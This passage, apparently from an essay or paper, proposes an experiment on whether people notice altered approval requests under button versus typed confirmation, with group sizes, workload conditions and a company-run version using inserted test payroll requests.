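Everybody would use the same protected page, so that differences in the channel couldn't affect the result. The study would run for at least two weeks, because a single session can't show whether people keep reading. Half of each group would handle four requests a day and the other half forty. In the fourth group, the altered term would have to be one that the person supplies, or the researchers would at least have to report those cases separately.

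For each altered request, the researchers would need to record both whether the person noticed the change and whether the action would have run. With a button these are nearly the same, since only the person can stop the action. With typing, the manager might miss the change but type "j.ortiz" from the brief, and the software would block the action because the entry didn't match the request. The researchers should also count how many legitimate requests people refused or left unanswered, since retyping seems to have deterred people from granting harmless permissions as well as dangerous ones.

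About 100 people in each of the eight groups would be enough to tell a 60% rate of wrong approvals from a 40% rate, if each person saw one altered request. Comparing several pairs of groups would require somewhat more people. Eight hundred professional approvers are hard to recruit, so a first study could use only the groups with forty requests a day, where habituation should be strongest.

A company can run a smaller version on its own staff. It can occasionally insert an altered request that the payroll system will refuse whatever the manager answers, and count how often the manager approves it. A few dozen such requests, spread over a year and several managers, would give a rough value of h for that company. They would also give managers the quick feedback that real mistakes seldom provide, as long as the company uses the results to fix the page and not to discipline the managers who approved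 the altered requests.
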